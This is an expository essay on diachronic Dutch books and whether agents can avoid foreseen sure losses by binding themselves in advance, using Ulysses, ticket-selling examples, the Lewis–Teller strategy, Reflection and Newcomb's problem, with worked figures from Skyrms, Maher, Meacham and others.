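# Binding oneself in advance as a defence against diachronic Dutch books

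## Sure losses over time and the theories of choice involved

A diachronic Dutch book, sometimes called a "Dutch strategy", is a set of offers made at different times that together guarantee the agent a loss, although each is acceptable to the agent when it is made. Philosophers construct such books to argue that a way of changing one's beliefs, or a theory of how to choose, is irrational. One reply is that an agent that foresees the loss could bind itself beforehand by removing a later choice, as a driver might hand over the car keys before a party so as not to be able to drive home. Whether this reply works depends on parts of decision theory, the study of rational choice, and on what a guaranteed loss shows.

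### Credences as prices

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number between 0 and 1. Dutch book arguments link credences to action through betting prices. Hájek, in *Dutch Book Arguments*, gives the usual rule: an agent has credence p in a proposition exactly when a bet that pays S if the proposition is true, and nothing otherwise, is worth p × S to the agent. An agent with credence ½ in heads values a bet that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents, and will buy or sell it at that price.

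Expected utility explains why that price looks right. The utility of an outcome measures how much the agent wants it, and the expected utility of an act is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If small sums are worth their face value to the agent, buying a bet on X with prize S at price C has an expected utility of P(X) × S − C, which is zero when C equals P(X) × S. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, points out that an agent whose credences break the laws of probability may not be maximising expected utility, so one cannot simply assume that it will trade at these prices. Like most of the literature, Rabinowicz sets this worry aside.

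Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and 0.6 that it will not. A bookmaker sells it a bet on rain and a bet on no rain, each paying $1 if it wins, for $0.60 each. Exactly one bet wins, so the agent spends $1.20, collects $1 and loses $0.20 whether or not it rains. By the agent's own credences, though, each bet had an expected net value of 0.6 × $1 − $0.60 = 0. This is a one-time, or synchronic, Dutch book. The fault lies in the credences, which add up to 1.2 when the laws of probability require 1. If they were 0.4 and 0.4, the bookmaker would instead buy both bets from the agent for $0.80 and collect $1.

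Frank Ramsey sketched the idea in 1926. The general theorem states that any betting prices that violate the laws of probability allow a Dutch book. John Kemeny and R. Sherman Lehman each proved the converse in 1955, that prices which obey the laws allow none. Hájek insists that the argument needs both halves, because the risk of a Dutch book is a reason to obey the laws only if obeying them removes that risk.

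The agent in the rain example loses because it considers the bets one at a time. If the bookmaker offered the pair as a single purchase, $1.20 for a certain $1, the agent would see the loss and refuse. Rabinowicz calls an agent that decides piecemeal "disunified" and argues that all these schemes depend on disunity, provided the victim can do logic and arithmetic and prefers more to less. When the bets are offered at the same time, the agent can easily avoid the loss by considering them together and declining.

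### Offers at different times

When bets are offered over time, the agent may never be able to decide on all of them at once. On Monday it can accept or refuse Monday's offer, but it will decide on Tuesday's offer on Tuesday, with whatever credences and desires it has then. The bookmaker can also make a later offer depend on news that arrives in between.

Two assumptions hold throughout: the agent knows the rules and all possible offers in advance, and the bookmaker knows nothing about the world that the agent does not. Gustafsson (2022) gives the reason in *Money-Pump Arguments*: losing to someone who knows more than you need not be a sign of irrationality. Hájek thinks the restriction on the bookmaker is unnecessary, because a bookmaker who knows how the bets will turn out can take your money in the actual circumstances but not, by that knowledge alone, in all possible ones. That seems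 right for a fixed list of bets, but it fails once the offers can vary with the facts. A bookmaker who knew tomorrow's weather could sell the bet on rain only when it was going to stay dry, and the bet on no rain only when it was going to rain. A customer who did not know this rule would lose either way, even with impeccable credences.

A decision tree sets out choices of this sort. Each point at which the agent chooses is a node, each act open to it there is a branch, and each path through the tree ends in an outcome. Suppose that on Monday the agent can buy a concert ticket for $5, and that on Monday it values going at $8. It knows that by Tuesday it will be tired and will value going at only $2, and that a dealer will then offer $3 for the ticket. The tree has two nodes:

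- On Monday the agent buys or declines. Declining ends the matter at $0.
- On Tuesday, if it has bought, it keeps the ticket (a gain of $3 on Monday's valuation) or sells it (a loss of $2).

A myopic agent, which judges each offer as if no other were coming, buys on Monday, sells on Tuesday and ends up $2 poorer. An agent that uses backward induction avoids this loss by considering Tuesday's choice first. It would sell on Tuesday, since $3 is more than $2, so buying on Monday would lose it $2. Declining would let it break even, so it declines.

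Foresight helped in that case because refusing once on Monday ended the dealings. In a variant, the agent already owns the ticket, and the dealer will offer $3 for it on Tuesday unless the agent pays $1 on Monday to keep the dealer away. As before, the agent would sell on Tuesday. On Monday it values the ticket at $8, so it pays $1 to keep the ticket rather than end up with $3. If it had refused both offers, it would have kept the ticket for free and been $1 better off on both Monday's and Tuesday's valuations. This meets Gustafsson's test for exploitation, because the agent knew the whole decision problem in advance and still paid for something it could have kept for free.

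Critics object that backward induction in general requires the agent to trust that it will choose rationally at every later node, even at nodes it could reach only by having chosen irrationally. Rabinowicz and Gustafsson both take this objection seriously, and both show that a weaker assumption is enough for trees in which the recommended act at each node ends the sequence. The ticket trees have that form. In the second one, suppose the agent could reach Tuesday without having made a mistake. It would then still be rational on Tuesday and would sell, which would make refusing to pay on Monday a mistake. This contradicts the supposition, so refusing on Monday is irrational. The argument requires no assumption about how the agent would behave after a mistake.

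A further premise of backward induction, and one that is harder to do without, is that the merits of an act at a node depend only on what the agent can still reach from there, so earlier plans are irrelevant. Irresolute agents choose this way, deciding afresh at each point, whereas resolute agents carry out the plan they adopted.

### Newcomb's problem

Some diachronic Dutch books target an agent's credences, and others target the way it calculates expected utility. The second kind grew out of a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A very reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left it empty if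 it predicted that the agent would take both.

| | Million in the opaque box | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Expected utility weights outcomes by probabilities, and the puzzle turns on which probabilities to use. Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by the outcomes to expect given that one performs it. It uses the probability of each state S conditional on the act A:

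EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A & S)

Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it can be expected to cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several versions, which agree in ordinary cases. In David Lewis's, the states are hypotheses K about how the things the agent cares about depend causally on its acts, and their probabilities are not conditional on the act:

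EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* analyses Newcomb's problem with a credence of 95% that the prediction is correct. For EDT, taking one box is worth 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000 and taking both is worth 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000, so EDT recommends taking one. CDT uses the same probability q that the million is there for both options, because the money is already in place. Taking one box is then worth q × £1,000,000 and taking both is worth q × £1,000,000 + £1,000, so CDT recommends taking both for every value of q.

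Defenders of one-boxing point out that one-boxers nearly always leave with a million and two-boxers with a thousand. Two-boxers reply that the rich one-boxers had better options, and that a friend who could see inside the opaque box would advise taking both boxes whatever it held. Some two-boxers add that it would still have been wise to commit to one box before the prediction. Philosophers have not reached a consensus after more than fifty years.

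In *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) take this deadlock as a reason to look for a different kind of case. A two-boxer in Newcomb's problem misses a fortune but does not hand over any money, and one that expects the opaque box to be empty will not pay more than $1,000 to play. If CDT led an agent to give money away when it could have kept it, the loss would be harder to explain as bad luck in the agent's options. They also prefer cases with a sure loss to cases with an expected loss, because the two theories disagree about which probability function to use in calculating an expected loss, while a sure loss is a loss whichever function is used.

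### Does a sure loss show irrationality?

Someone who bets on a fair coin at fair odds and loses has made no mistake, because they could have won. The rain bettor was certain to lose, and it could have worked this out without learning anything about the weather. Ramsey, and later Brian Skyrms, put the fault in the agent's evaluations and treated the lost money as a dramatic way of exposing it. The agent values a guaranteed dollar at $1.20 when it comes as two bets but at $1 when it comes as cash, so its choices depend on how someone describes the options. On this reading, the size of the loss hardly matters, and neither does whether a bookmaker ever offers the bets.

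The argument depends heavily on this reading, because it is weak as practical advice. Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the mere possibility of a sure loss should matter, and recalls Lewis's remark that "there aren't so many sneaky Dutchmen around". An agent that meets one can refuse to bet. Hájek observes that a sure loss can also be better than a risky one, since losing a penny for certain is better than a 0.999 chance of losing a million dollars. Finally, two bets together may not be worth the sum of their separate values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone with $4 who needs $2 for the bus and would happily make either of two $2 bets, but not both.

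Spreading the offers over time raises further doubts about whether a sure loss shows irrationality. David Christensen compares the agent's earlier and later selves to a husband and wife who disagree about the odds. A bookmaker can profit from their disagreement, though neither of them need be irrational. The comparison is less persuasive when the agent already plans how it will change its mind, because that plan is part of its present outlook.

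The objection that bears most directly on binding is Isaac Levi's, which Rabinowicz reports at length. In a one-time book, the agent could have refused everything and been better off however the world turned out. In a diachronic book, it never has that option. On Monday the ticket holder can choose whether to pay the dealer that day, but it can't choose to refuse on both days, because it can only predict what it will do on Tuesday. It therefore never picks an act when a surely better one is available. Levi likens its loss to a tax on having certain preferences, and he doesn't think rationality requires avoiding taxes.

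Gustafsson, discussing cyclic preferences, answers that the argument is meant to show a fault in the structure of the agent's preferences, not in the first choice. That structure prevents the agent from securing the free outcome. This answer is strong when the preferences stay the same throughout, as they do in Gustafsson's cases. It is less convincing against the ticket holder, whose only fault is being tired on Tuesday.

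Rabinowicz replies to Levi by changing the story so that the agent could settle the whole sequence on Monday but never does. Refusing everything is then an option after all, and the diachronic book is on a par with the one-time book. Levi answers that this agent's mistake is ignoring an available option, whatever the agent believes or prefers. Rabinowicz finds this too demanding, since everyone ignores most of their options most of the time. He concludes that the books support only the conditional advice that an agent who is going to decide piecemeal should have beliefs and preferences that make it safe to do so.

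Much therefore depends on whether the agent can settle Tuesday's choice on Monday. In their Dutch book against CDT, Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that it cannot. Rabinowicz allows that an agent may not be able to control its choices far enough into the future. Yet the ticket holder does remove Tuesday's choice by paying the dealer a dollar to stay away. This raises the question of why an agent that foresees the loss cannot bind itself for free.

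## Binding, resolve and foresight: the kinds of agent

In ordinary speech, both a driver who hands over the car keys and a dieter who firmly decides to skip dessert have "precommitted". Decision theorists need more precise terms, because a bookmaker may be able to exploit one of these people and not the other. Their usual example is Ulysses, who must sail past the island of the Sirens. Their singing makes anyone who hears it want to land, which is fatal.

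If Ulysses is myopic, he sails past the Sirens without considering their song, and dies. If he uses foresight, he predicts what the song will do to him and takes a longer route home. He could also bind himself, which means acting now to remove or fix a later choice, by having his crew tie him to the mast. If he is resolute, he sails past with his hands free and longs to land, but holds his course because he had decided to. Resolve differs from binding in that he could still turn the ship.

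Hammond (2026), in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, presents the story of Ulysses and the Sirens as four decision trees, each more detailed than the last. The early sailors see only a short route and a detour. A sailor who knows about the song sees a further choice at the island, predicts that he would stay, and takes the detour. The sorceress Circe then tells Ulysses about wax for the ears, and finally about the rope, which lets him hear the song and still get home early. He can wait to decide about the rope until the ship has turned towards the island, but he must decide before he hears any singing. His crew have wax in their ears and orders to tighten the knots if he begs for release, so he stays bound even if he changes his mind.

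Suppose that before the voyage Ulysses assigns a utility of 10 to hearing the song and sailing home freely, 9 to doing so tied to the mast (which is humiliating), 6 to the detour and 0 to dying on the island. He gets 0 if he is myopic, 6 if he has foresight but no rope, 9 if he has foresight and a rope, and 10 if he is resolute. Resolve gives the best outcome, but in Hammond's telling no sailor who heard the song had ever had the willpower to leave.

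### Myopia and foresight

The classification goes back to the economist Robert Strotz. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), he asked whether someone who plans their spending over many years will keep to the plan when free to reconsider it, even if everything turns out as expected. The answer depends on how they discount the future. Suppose a person gives the current year a weight of 1, next year 0.5 and the year after 0.4. In 1956 they weight 1957 against 1958 at 0.5 to 0.4, a ratio of 1.25. When 1957 arrives, the weights are 1 and 0.5, a ratio of 2, so they now want to spend more that year than they had planned, although they have learned nothing new. Strotz proved that the person is sure to keep to the plan only if the weight falls by the same proportion every year, so that a year t years away has weight kᵗ for some constant k. The ratio between the weights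 of any two given years then stays the same as time passes.

Strotz calls a person who does not notice the inconsistency a spendthrift. A person who does notice it can precommit, either irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for the later self. Strotz did this by choosing to receive his academic salary over twelve months rather than nine, and gave up the interest. The other option is "consistent planning", which means looking for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Later writers call this sophisticated choice. It is the backward induction that the ticket buyer used, and an agent who reasons this way is foresighted.

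"Myopic" covers more than one failing. Strictly, it means ignoring later offers, as the myopic ticket buyer did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes a naive agent, which looks ahead but assumes it can follow any path through the tree, so it sets off on the best one. A naive Ulysses plans to hear the song and sail on, and is then surprised at himself. Strotz's spendthrift is naive in this way, whereas Hammond's early sailors had never heard of the Sirens. All these kinds of agent would die on the Sirens' island, but elsewhere their behaviour can differ. A naive agent will pay the deposit on a course it will never finish, while a strictly myopic one considers only the deposit and keeps its money.

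### Resolve

Strotz's scheme has no separate place for willpower. Shefrin and Thaler (1978), in *An Economic Theory of Self-Control*, considered self-control the essence of the problem and complained that economists had discussed precommitment without dealing directly with self-control. The philosopher Edward McClennen gave willpower a place, under the name of resolute choice, in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Jaffray (1998), in *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty*, quotes McClennen's description of resolute choice as "a cooperative arrangement" between an agent's present self and its future selves. The selves can compromise on a plan, so the earliest need not simply dictate it to the others.

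Jaffray gives an example in which foresight leads to a certain loss and resolve would avoid it. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mix. Someone will toss a fair coin and then draw a ball. The agent dislikes unknown odds. It values a $100 prize on red at $33.33, as the odds suggest, but a $100 prize on black alone, or on yellow alone, at only (say) $25. At the start it has two options:

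- "Down" pays $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.
- "Up" lets the agent see the coin first. It then chooses between $100 on red and a mixed offer: $2 for certain, plus $100 on black (after heads) or on yellow (after tails).

The prize in Down has a known chance of one in three, because black and yellow together make up two thirds of the balls and the coin picks either colour with equal probability. The agent therefore values Down at $34.33. Going up and taking the mixed offer wins the same prize in the same cases and always pays $1 more. But once the coin has landed, the mixed offer is a bet on a single colour at unknown odds. The agent values that bet at $27, so it would bet on red instead. A foresighted agent knows this, so it values Up at $33.33 and goes down. A resolute agent goes up, takes the mixed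 offer as planned and ends up $1 better off, as does an agent that can leave irrevocable instructions with a broker before the coin toss. The agent's tastes never change, and it learns only how the coin landed. Jaffray points out that an agent that maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' rule would not have this trouble.

It is less clear how a resolute agent keeps to its plan. Rabinowicz distinguishes two accounts. Adopting the plan may change what the agent later prefers, or its commitment may override its preferences, which is how Rabinowicz reads McClennen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that both are awkward. If the agent cares about honouring its plans, that concern belongs in the description of the outcomes, so the agent is doing what it prefers. If it acts against everything it prefers, the word "preference" seems to have lost its meaning. The entry suggests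 that defenders of resolve may have in mind later "choice points" at which the agent is not free to choose.

### Extra acts or extra willpower

*Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) offers the most exact treatment of what it means for an agent to be able to bind itself. It could mean that the agent has extra acts available, each of which leads to the outcome of some course of action, or that the agent has extra willpower and does whatever it has planned.

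Meacham defines the extra acts using decision trees. A decision problem consists of the agent's credences, its utilities and the acts open to it, and a comprehensive strategy assigns an act to every decision problem. The "binding closure" of a tree is that tree with a binding act added at each node for every comprehensive strategy. A binding act takes the agent straight to the outcome it would have reached by following that strategy from that node. An agent can bind itself, in the sense of having extra acts, if its tree is the binding closure of some tree.

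Take Ulysses without a rope. At the start he chooses between the detour and the short route, and at the island between sailing on and landing. If one ignores decisions that never come up in the story, there are four strategies, and the closure adds four acts at the start:

| Act at the start | Outcome | Utility before the song |
|---|---|---|
| Take the detour | Home late | 6 |
| Take the short route and decide at the island | Dies there, as he predicts | 0 |
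| Bind himself to the short route and sailing on | Home early, having heard the song | 10 |
| Bind himself to the short route and landing | Dies there | 0 |
| Bind himself to the detour, and to sailing on if he ever reached the island | Home late | 6 |
| Bind himself to the detour, and to landing if he ever reached the island | Home late | 6 |

The island node also gets binding acts, but they only duplicate sailing on and landing, since nothing is left to decide after that. At the start, expected utility theory now recommends the act worth 10. A real rope falls short of this ideal because Ulysses loses some dignity by being tied up, and because the rope rules out landing without settling anything else about the voyage. Meacham allows for the second difference with "partially binding acts", which remove some later options and leave the rest of the tree unchanged.

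Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, hold that agents who obey standard decision theory can do much better if they are able to bind themselves. Meacham observes that this is true if binding means having extra acts available, but false if it means having extra willpower. Suppose Ulysses has an iron will and obeys expected utility theory at every node. If his plan follows the theory throughout, willpower makes no difference. Landing would maximise expected utility once he had heard the song, so at the start he takes the detour, as he would have done without the willpower. If he instead plans to hear the song and sail on, carrying out the plan would violate the theory at the island, and he would no longer be an agent who obeys it. The rope avoids this conflict because tying himself up maximises expected utility when he does it and leaves him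 nothing to decide afterwards.

This does not make willpower irrational, which is a separate and disputed matter. The argument also assumes that making a plan does not change the agent's later utilities. If resolving to sail on made Ulysses want to sail on, he could obey the theory and get home with a utility of 10. But resolving would then fix his later choice, which is a form of binding. Meacham concedes in a footnote that one might model an iron will this way. An agent is therefore resolute if it could still do otherwise when the time comes but does not, and has bound itself if it could not, even if the constraint is only mental.

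### Changing the rule, and rules that need no prior act

An agent might also change the rule it will later use to make decisions. Suppose Circe had a potion that makes people act on whatever they wanted before they heard the song. Drinking it is the best option by the rule Ulysses follows at the start. At the island he still has a choice, but he makes it by a different rule. Judged from the start, the potion and the rope achieve the same result, so changing the rule in this way counts as a kind of binding. Arntzenius and colleagues also count it as binding, since they include causing oneself to become someone who follows a plan unreflectively. It seems the riskier kind, because the new rule may also govern decisions that nobody considered when adopting it.

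A policy rule requires no prior act. An agent who follows one works out which policy was best from some stated earlier point, and performs the act it prescribes. Meacham constructs such rules and stresses that they need neither willpower nor an earlier commitment. Resolve, by contrast, requires an earlier plan. Suppose a storm carries Ulysses to the island in his sleep, before he has made any plan. A resolute Ulysses has no plan to keep, so he lands. If he instead follows a policy rule that ranks policies by what he wanted before the voyage, he sails on.

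### Which agents a bookmaker can exploit

An agent can have resolve, binding devices, both or neither. The table assumes that the agent knows all the possible offers in advance and prefers more money to less. "Safe" means safe from a sure loss.

| | No binding device | Binding device available |
|---|---|---|
| Irresolute agent | Exploitable; foresight helps only in some trees | Exploitable if myopic; safe if foresighted, apart from the cost of the device |
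| Resolute agent | Safe once it has adopted a plan | Safe, and has no need of the device |

Foresight was enough to protect the ticket buyer, but Rabinowicz shows that it can fail against a persistent bookmaker, who makes the later offers even if the agent refuses the earlier ones.

A free binding device would close that gap, but a myopic agent would see no reason to use it. The device must also be available before the first offer and cover the choices that matter. If it isn't free, its price can itself be the loss. The ticket holder who paid the dealer $1 to stay away was an irresolute, foresighted agent buying a binding device from the person exploiting it. The more offers there are, the more reliable the device must be. A one-in-ten-million chance of slipping each time hardly matters with two offers, but Arntzenius and colleagues note that in an endless series, if the chances are independent,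 the agent is practically certain to slip infinitely often.

A resolute agent compares accepting the whole series of bets with refusing them all, and prefers to refuse because the series guarantees a loss. It remains vulnerable if the bookmaker approaches before the agent has a plan, or offers a bet that the plan does not cover.

### Hard cases

The ticket holder, again, will value the concert at $2 on Tuesday and be offered $3 for the ticket. Suppose that on Monday it promises a friend $2 if it sells. Selling would then bring in only $1, so it keeps the ticket and never has to pay the friend. Strotz counts such penalties as precommitment. This seems right, because the promise ensures that the agent won't sell, even though it still can and is still doing what its theory recommends on Tuesday. A penalty of 50 cents would be too small, since the agent would sell anyway and end up worse off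 than if it had promised nothing. For Ulysses, who was ready to die to hear the song, no penalty would have been large enough.

A side bet against oneself is much the same as a penalty. Suppose the ticket holder offers its friend an even bet of $2 that it will keep the ticket. Keeping it would then be worth $4 on Tuesday and selling it $1, so the agent would keep it. A friend who can work this out would decline the bet because she would lose. She would agree to receive $2 if the agent sells and pay nothing if it doesn't, but that arrangement is the same as the penalty.

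An agent can form a sincere intention for free and without a friend's help. For a resolute agent, adopting the plan is enough. Arntzenius and colleagues argue that a plan an irresolute agent can revise is no help, because the agent will have a compelling reason to revise it when the time comes. They make an exception for an agent that is indifferent between its later options. If forming an intention makes the useful option more likely, such an agent would be irrational not to form one. The ticket holder is not indifferent on Tuesday, so intending on Monday to keep the ticket would not be enough.

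Finally, suppose a program maximises expected utility and can rewrite its own code on Monday. If it inserts a line that rejects Tuesday's offer whatever the rest of the code computes, it has bound itself with respect to one choice. If it replaces its whole decision procedure, it has modified itself. Both measures can fail if the program can edit its code again on Tuesday before the dealer calls. If its decision procedure is unchanged and favours selling, the program will delete the inserted line and sell. A new procedure will stay in place only if it does not recommend switching back. Meacham calls a rule "self-recommending" when, by the rule's own standard, no way of acting is better than that of an agent who follows it. A program whose new procedure passes this test by Tuesday's credences and utilities has no reason to undo the change. A program that has only added a line needs to make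 itself unable to edit that line, just as Ulysses needed a crew who could not hear him.

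## Sure loss from a foreseen change of belief

A bookmaker can profit from an agent's future change of belief in the same way as from the ticket holder's change of taste. David Lewis built a diachronic Dutch book against agents that revise their credences by any rule other than conditionalisation, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. According to this argument, an agent that learns E, and nothing more, should then have the credence in A that it previously had in A given E, written P(A | E), which equals P(A and E) divided by P(E).

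### The Lewis–Teller strategy

Let A be the proposition that it will rain on Wednesday, and E the proposition that the barometer will fall on Tuesday. On Monday an agent has P(E) = 0.5 and P(A | E) = 0.6. Its rule for revising its beliefs, however, will give it a credence of only 0.4 in A if it learns E. A bookmaker who knows the rule proposes three deals:

- Bet 1, on Monday, costs $0.60 and pays $1 if A is true. If E turns out to be false, the bookmaker cancels the bet and returns the $0.60.
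- Bet 2, also on Monday, costs $0.10 and pays $0.20 if E is true.
- On Tuesday, if E is true, the bookmaker offers to buy Bet 1 back for $0.40.

By the agent's credences at the time of each deal, every price is fair. The agent accepts all three.

| | E is true | E is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −$0.60 | $0 (price returned) |
| Bet 2 | −$0.10 + $0.20 | −$0.10 |
| Sale of Bet 1 | +$0.40 | no offer |
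| Total | −$0.10 | −$0.10 |

Wednesday's weather makes no difference, because by then the agent has either sold Bet 1 or got its money back. The agent loses money by buying Bet 1 at $0.60 and selling it at $0.40, which happens only if E is true. Bet 2 spreads that loss evenly over both cases, which turns an expected loss into a sure one.

*A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) gives the general formula. If the agent's new credence is below P(A | E) by δ, the agent loses δ × P(E), which here is 0.2 × 0.5, or $0.10. If the new credence is above P(A | E), the bookmaker reverses every trade. Two ordinary bets, each costing $0.30, can replace the bet with the refund clause. One pays $1 if A and E are both true, and the other pays $0.60 if E is false.

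An agent that conditionalises is safe from a diachronic Dutch book. Skyrms notes that a bookmaker could achieve nothing against it by betting on both days that the bookmaker couldn't also achieve by betting on Monday alone. If the agent's credences obey the laws of probability, no set of bets made on Monday alone can guarantee it a loss.

The strategy works only if the bookmaker knows on Monday which way the agent will stray, so it fails against an agent with no settled rule. Skyrms accepts that the argument does not show that everyone must have a rule. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, states two more assumptions: exactly one of the possible pieces of evidence will be true, and the agent will not mistake which one it has received.

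### Trusting one's future credences

In 1984 Bas van Fraassen extended the argument to an agent's opinions about its own future opinions. His principle, Reflection, concerns the agent's present credence function P₀ and its credence function at some later time, P₁:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

The agent's current credence in A, conditional on its later having credence r in A, should be r. This means treating its later self as an expert. If it thinks its credence in A tomorrow is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.5, its credence today must be 0.7.

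The same three deals work against an agent that violates Reflection. Let E now be the proposition that on Tuesday the agent's credence in rain will be 0.4. If the agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.6 in rain given E, it again loses $0.10 in either case.

Yet an agent can violate Reflection by expecting to become a worse judge. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, imagines someone who is sure that they can't drive safely after ten drinks, and that after ten drinks they would think they could. If they know they will have ten drinks tonight, Reflection requires them to be certain now that they will be able to drive safely afterwards.

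Van Fraassen tried to make the principle more plausible by treating a credence as a commitment, which a person of integrity must stand behind. Someone who admits they might not marry you even if they promised to has undermined the promise in advance. Maher answers that a credence commits an agent only to the choices they make while they hold it. This morning the drinker declines to endorse tonight's commitments, but doesn't expect to break them. The drinker is more like someone who thinks it would be foolish to promise to marry you.

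### Seeing the loss coming

Maher also denies that the book works, developing a point of Levi's. On Monday the agent can predict that it will sell on Tuesday if E is true. Buying the first two bets therefore loses $0.10 for certain, while refusing them costs nothing, so a foresighted agent refuses. Refusing is compatible with $0.60 being a fair price, which Maher explains by comparing the buy-back offer to a tax. Someone with a credence of ½ in rain may turn down an even-money bet on it if they must pay tax on their winnings and cannot deduct their losses.

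Skyrms asks why the bookmaker should stop offering bets after a refusal. In Lewis's strategy the Tuesday offer depends only on E, and an agent that doesn't own Bet 1 can still sell a bet on rain for $0.40 that pays the buyer $1 if it rains. By Monday's credences, that payout costs the agent $0.60 on average if E is true, so the agent expects to lose $0.20 on the deal. Since E has probability 0.5, refusing on Monday has an expected value of −$0.10, the same as buying.

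The bookmaker can break the tie by paying the agent a cent for every deal it accepts. If the agent buys on Monday, it loses 7 cents if E is true and 8 cents if E is false. If it refuses on Monday, it expects to lose 9.5 cents. So it buys, knowing that it will lose. Skyrms concludes that "seeing it coming" does not help.

The Tuesday offer is also credible. A bookmaker who starts with the agent's own credences and conditionalises will value a $1 bet on rain at $0.60 once the barometer has fallen, so he will gladly buy one for about $0.40.

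This answers Maher's objection, but it also makes the agent's choice on Monday look more sensible. Refusing would have left the agent with a gamble rather than a sure loss: nothing if the barometer holds, a gain of 41 cents if it falls and Wednesday is dry, and a loss of 59 cents if it falls and Wednesday is wet. The agent prefers a small certain loss to a gamble with a larger expected loss. If it has made a mistake, the mistake is in how it will revise its beliefs, or in its failure to do anything about that.

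Rabinowicz points out that the argument also requires the agent to expect to respond to Tuesday's offer in the same way whatever it does on Monday. If buying Monday's bets caused the agent to refuse Tuesday's offer, it would avoid the sure loss. But such a causal link could just as easily work against the agent, unless the agent had set it up on purpose by binding itself.

### Paying to have the offer withdrawn

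The bookmaker can also exploit the agent's foresight by charging it to withdraw an offer. Suppose that the agent already owns Bet 1 on Monday, and that the bookmaker will offer $0.40 for it on Tuesday if E is true. The agent will be indifferent to that price on Tuesday, so we assume that it sells or that the bookmaker adds a fraction of a cent. On Monday, the agent thinks that the bet will be worth $0.60 if E is true, so it expects to lose $0.20 by selling in that case. Since it gives E a probability of 0.5, its expected loss is 0.5 × $0.20 = $0.10, and it will pay up to that amount to have the offer withdrawn.

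Suppose it pays $0.09. Like the ticket holder, it has then bought a binding device from the person exploiting it. Whatever the barometer and the weather do, it ends up with nine cents less than it started with, a loss it could have avoided by saying no on Tuesday.

A myopic agent would ignore Tuesday's offer until Tuesday, and then sell the bet if the barometer had fallen. By Monday's credences that is a bad sale, but if Wednesday is dry, the agent will have received 40 cents for a worthless bet. Here only the foresighted agent is sure to end up worse off than if it had refused every deal.

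If the agent could bind itself without paying the bookmaker, there are two things it might fix in advance. One is the later sale, which it could prevent by leaving Bet 1 with a broker under orders not to sell before Wednesday. But its credence in rain would still drop to 0.4, and the bookmaker could ask it to sell a fresh bet on rain. The orders would therefore have to cover every bet on A, and ideally every other decision that depends on the weather, such as whether to leave the umbrella at home.

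The other is the later credence. If the agent could ensure on Monday that learning E would leave it with a credence of 0.6, it would have no reason to accept the $0.40 offer or any variant of it. Skyrms in effect considers this possibility by letting the agent choose its updating rule before any betting starts, against a bookmaker with the same initial credences. Conditionalising then has an expected value of zero, and every other rule has a negative expected value. An agent that can choose its rule should therefore choose conditionalisation. This conclusion is much less controversial than the claim that an agent stuck with a different rule is irrational.

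A third way to close the gap, without binding, is for the agent to lower its present P(A | E) to 0.4, to match what it will think on Tuesday. Reflection demands this of an agent that can't change its later credence, though it means adopting the mistaken credence early. Skyrms finds this odd, since it would have Ulysses become certain before the voyage that sailing would be safe if he heard the Sirens. He adds that rationality does not require an agent to do whatever it takes to be coherent.

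### Drugs, persuasion and forgetting

Whether to fix the sale or the credence depends on why the credence will change. Christensen imagines a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. According to Reflection, someone who is sure they will take it should already be 99% confident that they can fly. The sensible response is to distrust the later belief and, if possible, to lock the window before taking the drug.

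Maher shows that Reflection can even require people to take such drugs. A bookmaker offers you $1 if you call a coin toss correctly and charges you $2 if you get it wrong, so you decline. A free and harmless pill would make you certain of the outcome, but you have no idea whether you would be certain of heads or of tails. If you satisfied Reflection, you would now be sure of winning the bet you would make after taking the pill, so you ought to take it. But taking the pill amounts to calling at random, which loses 50 cents on average. A sensible person violates Reflection and declines the pill, which protects their later credence and loses them nothing.

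Maher generalises this into a theorem that, other things being equal, an act that may bring about a change of credence that violates Reflection never has a higher expected utility than one that avoids such a change. "Other things being equal" means, among other conditions, that you learn nothing from the act that you would not learn anyway, and that the act affects your prospects only through your later choices. It is therefore usually irrational to bring about such a change, but not to foresee one.

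Sometimes the distortion comes with useful information. You are 90% sure that Persi, a magician, knows how a coin will land, but he is so persuasive that you will become certain of whatever he tells you. Maher puts the value of talking to him at 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70. If Persi guesses when he doesn't know, half his guesses will be right, so Briggs sets the chance that he is right at 95%, which raises the value to $0.85. Talking to him is worthwhile, even though you know it will leave you overconfident. By the formula above, a bookmaker could exploit a rise from 0.95 to 1 in your credence in heads for 2.5 cents per dollar staked (0.05 × 0.5). If you refused to meet Persi, you would protect your credence but lose the information. It would be better to meet him and limit in advance how much you can bet.

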